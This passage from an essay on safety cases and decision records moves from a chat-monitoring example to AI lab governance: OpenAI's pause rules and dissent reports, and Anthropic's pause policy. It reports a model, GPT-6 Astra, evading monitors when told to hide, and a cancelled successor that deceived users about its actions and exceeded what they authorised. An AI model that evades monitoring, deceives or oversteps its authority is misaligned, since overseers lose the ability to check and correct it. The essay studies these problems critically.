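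| Reopens if | Reviewers refer fewer than ten people to the police in a quarter. Speakers of any language get wrongful flags at more than twice the average rate. A user whom reviewers cleared attacks someone. A less intrusive method finds at least 80 dangerous users. Something goes wrong that no test anticipated. Staff review stops 30 days later unless Adeyemi has published a new decision. The claim expires on 31 December in any case. |

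The record includes the rejected options so that a reader can disagree with the choice. Someone who thinks that finding five additional dangerous users justifies intruding on the privacy of 9,000 more people can see that the company rejected that option.

Numerical conditions need care because chance can trigger them. At the earlier rates, reviewers would refer about 78 people a year, or 20 a quarter. Chance alone would take that below ten in less than 1% of quarters. If the condition were "fewer than 18", chance would reopen the decision in about a third of quarters, and staff would soon stop taking the condition seriously.

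Without the 30-day deadline, a company could leave an awkward review unfinished for years, but possible victims lose some protection under it if Adeyemi is slow. OpenAI uses a much shorter deadline for its own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing if in doubt is the right default when a model could be breaking into something.

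The condition about unanticipated failures is vague, but an author can't list every problem in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. An entry set to reopen only when a score on an existing test fell would have stayed closed.

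### How far to trust the evidence

The entry gives the evidence, and a separate confidence argument explains how far readers can rely on it. Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed this separation in 2011. They argued that mixing the two produces a long argument in which readers can find neither the main claim nor the doubts about it. The confidence argument attaches to particular links in the safety argument. For each link, the author describes what is unknown, what the team did about it, and whether knowing it could change the decision.

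For the monitor, three links need this treatment:

- **From the trial to the figure of 85.** The second check wrongly cleared two of 36 threats, or about 6%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Staff would then see 73 dangerous users instead of 85, which is still more than the 60 they would see with the stricter monitor. The trial is weak evidence for the exact figure but good enough for choosing between those two options.
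- **From the setting to the claim.** The entry assumes 100 dangerous users. If there are only ten, staff would read about 1,000 harmless people's chats to find eight or nine of them, and the company might reasonably choose differently.
- **From referrals to safety.** The argument assumes that telling the police prevents attacks. The company has no data on this because the police don't report back. If referrals prevent nothing, the first rejected option, no staff review, was the better one.

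The last gap is the most serious, and more testing of the monitor would not close it. A reviewer who saw only the trial results might spend weeks on the 6% without ever asking about the police.

Doubts also accumulate along a chain of reasoning. If an argument has five independent steps and the author is 90% confident in each, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. But steps often aren't independent, and if the same person labelled the test chats for both automated checks, one misunderstanding about what counts as a threat could undermine both results.

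### Signs of a bad entry

A reviewer is more likely to see an entry like this one, which has four faults: "Monitoring is essential to user safety. We have mitigated the privacy impacts through strict access controls and will keep the system under review."

**It considers only one option.** Calling the monitor "essential" dismisses the alternatives without describing them. The reviewer should ask the team what else it tried and request the figures.

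The entry mentions "privacy impacts" but doesn't say who bears them, in this case about 1,000 harmless people whose chats a stranger reads. Once the entry identifies these people, the reviewer can ask whether anyone consulted them.

An author who describes a harm as "mitigated" should say how large it was before and after. For example, access controls might cut the number of staff who can open a flagged chat from 500 to 20. That is worth having, but just as many users have their chats read.

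The company's promise to keep the system "under review" includes no condition for reopening the decision. The company could honor that promise for ten years without changing anything.

An empty dissent field is a weaker sign. A small team may really agree, but if the monitor affects millions of people and nobody objected, the reviewer should find out who was asked.

### Paperwork and confirming evidence

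The best-known safety case to fail in this way is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a fire brought one down over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished the Nimrod's safety case only about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open", the engineering equivalent of "under review", and people on the project still treated the job as done.

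Habli and colleagues conclude that a safety case offers little if the organisation adopts the document without the way of thinking behind it. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning, makes a similar complaint about the company. *'Time for trial and error is over'*, in The Business Times, quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson is one former employee, but few people were better placed to judge whether the reports influenced the launches.

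Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Her argument explains why entries with a single option are so common, since the author of such an entry is collecting reasons for a choice the team has already made.

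Supporters of safety cases can't answer these critics with a strong record of results. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that industries adopted it on "face validity", meaning that it looks as if it should work. Good evidence would be hard to get, because major accidents are rare and safety cases usually arrived with new regulators and rules.

The Nimrod example shows only what happens when people write a safety case badly. But if teams with deadlines regularly write bad ones, that is a reason to doubt the method as well as the teams.

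A better reply is that authors should build the safety case throughout development, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. An author who starts after the product is finished can do little except defend it. Feakins and colleagues are answering a critic who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They respond that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Their response describes good practice, but the critic may have in mind what a company would do a week before launch.

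Another remedy is to pay someone to argue against the safety case. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point seems to rule out a shorter version, in which one person writes down the strongest objections and the safety case's authors have to answer them.

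### What OpenAI asks of its training teams

OpenAI adopted something close to that shorter version in its September 2026 guidelines, in which it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team writes a dissent report, in which they look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk independently. The training team has to respond to the report before the case goes to senior managers for review, each of whom has a veto.

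The guidelines also cover the other parts of an entry that companies tend to leave out:

- The senior leader of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- The team has a plan for stopping all affected runs if something, such as a new security flaw, invalidates the case.
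- After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause, publishes its findings and tells affected third parties as soon as possible.

The requirement to plan for invalidation is probably the most useful because it makes the team decide in advance what would prove its case wrong, which partly answers Leveson. But none of the reported requirements makes the team list the options it rejected or say who outside the company bears the risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a huge improvement.

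A dissent report works only if people feel free to write one and managers act on it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two employees who emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously. Under the new guidelines, the executives could still have gone ahead, but they would have had to answer the objection in a document that auditors could read.

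### Releasing Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public record of the launch, explains why the company went ahead. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected security restrictions better than Sol did.

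The overview covers the claim and the evidence fairly well. OpenAI also included the bad news about monitoring, which it could have left in the much longer system card. But the overview lists no rejected options, such as waiting for a version whose reasoning was easier to follow. It doesn't identify who would be harmed if Astra misbehaved unnoticed, record any internal disagreement or name the person who made the decision. It also gives no figure for the "significant compute cost" of the extra monitoring, although two weeks earlier Help Net Security had reported an estimate that OpenAI's internal monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

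The evidence for alignment also depends partly on the monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may misbehave less, or it may misbehave in ways that are harder to spot. The first explanation may well be right, since most of the worrying results came from tests in which the model was told to hide. But OpenAI would have to distinguish the two in a confidence argument, because it can't fully make up for weaker monitoring with a result that is believable only if the monitoring is good.

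OpenAI partly did this six days after the launch, when it added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The card's dated change log lets outsiders see what OpenAI added and when.

In the card, OpenAI also commits not to accept further loss of monitoring in future models "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. As Gizmodo pointed out, the company did not explain how it would define the limit. Martino Lena summarises the promise as a refusal to accept any further loss, which is stricter than what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI could keep its promise and still release a next model that is somewhat harder to monitor, or one that is much harder to monitor if it had a new kind of alignment test.

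A limit that outsiders could check might require monitors to catch at least 80% of planted misbehaviour on a fixed set of tests and raise false alarms on no more than 5% of harmless tasks. Both figures are invented. An independent assessor would have to run the tests, because the public can't see the model's full reasoning.

OpenAI has since shown that it will hold back a model, by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive about its own actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's claim that alignment is its main safeguard. It is weak evidence about the monitoring limit, because the reported problems were with the model's behaviour, not with how easy it was to monitor.

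Some critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same network layers several times, so a model can do more of its work without writing it down. OpenAI is confident that the design did not cause the change in Astra's control over its written reasoning. But several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that competitors would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. An entry for the Astra decision could have listed this risk under "who loses", since it would fall on people who never use OpenAI's products.

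In October, the three employees whom OpenAI had fired wrote to its board and safety committees, asking the company to preserve monitorability and protect open discussion. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns and agrees that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public learned of this dissent from a letter written after the firings, but it would have been better to include it in a dissent field in the September record.

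### Anthropic's pause rule

Anthropic faced the problem of competitors more directly. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, whether Anthropic pauses depends partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

A developer's promise to stop regardless of what others do could leave the public at greater risk. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may build the same models a few months later, and the careful one will have less influence over how the industry behaves.

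But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose three companies each promise to pause a dangerous project only if they are at least six months ahead, and all three are within two months of each other. None of them has to pause, however dangerous the project is. A close race is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners, so the promise stops applying when people need it most.

Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of the policy and see that the promise changed, which many companies don't make possible. Checking whether Anthropic has followed the new rule is much harder. They would need to know how it measures its lead and what its competitors have built but not released, which Anthropic itself doesn't fully know. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic had a clear enough lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year. But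 he was judging mainly from released products, and OpenAI had just shown that it had a model the public could not use.

An entry for this rule could still be useful. Each time competition leads Anthropic to decide against a pause, the company could record how large a lead it assumed, the evidence for that estimate, the safeguard that was inadequate and the people who bear the extra risk. If the nearest competitor later turned out to be a year behind, outsiders could hold the company to its reasoning. Anthropic might have to keep the estimate confidential at first, but could show it to the outside reviewers of its risk reports and publish it a year later.

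Shared rules would reduce the need for such estimates. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers stop at agreed thresholds until they can show that their safeguards are adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check. If developers agree on a figure, OpenAI could also use it to define the limit it promised when it released Astra.
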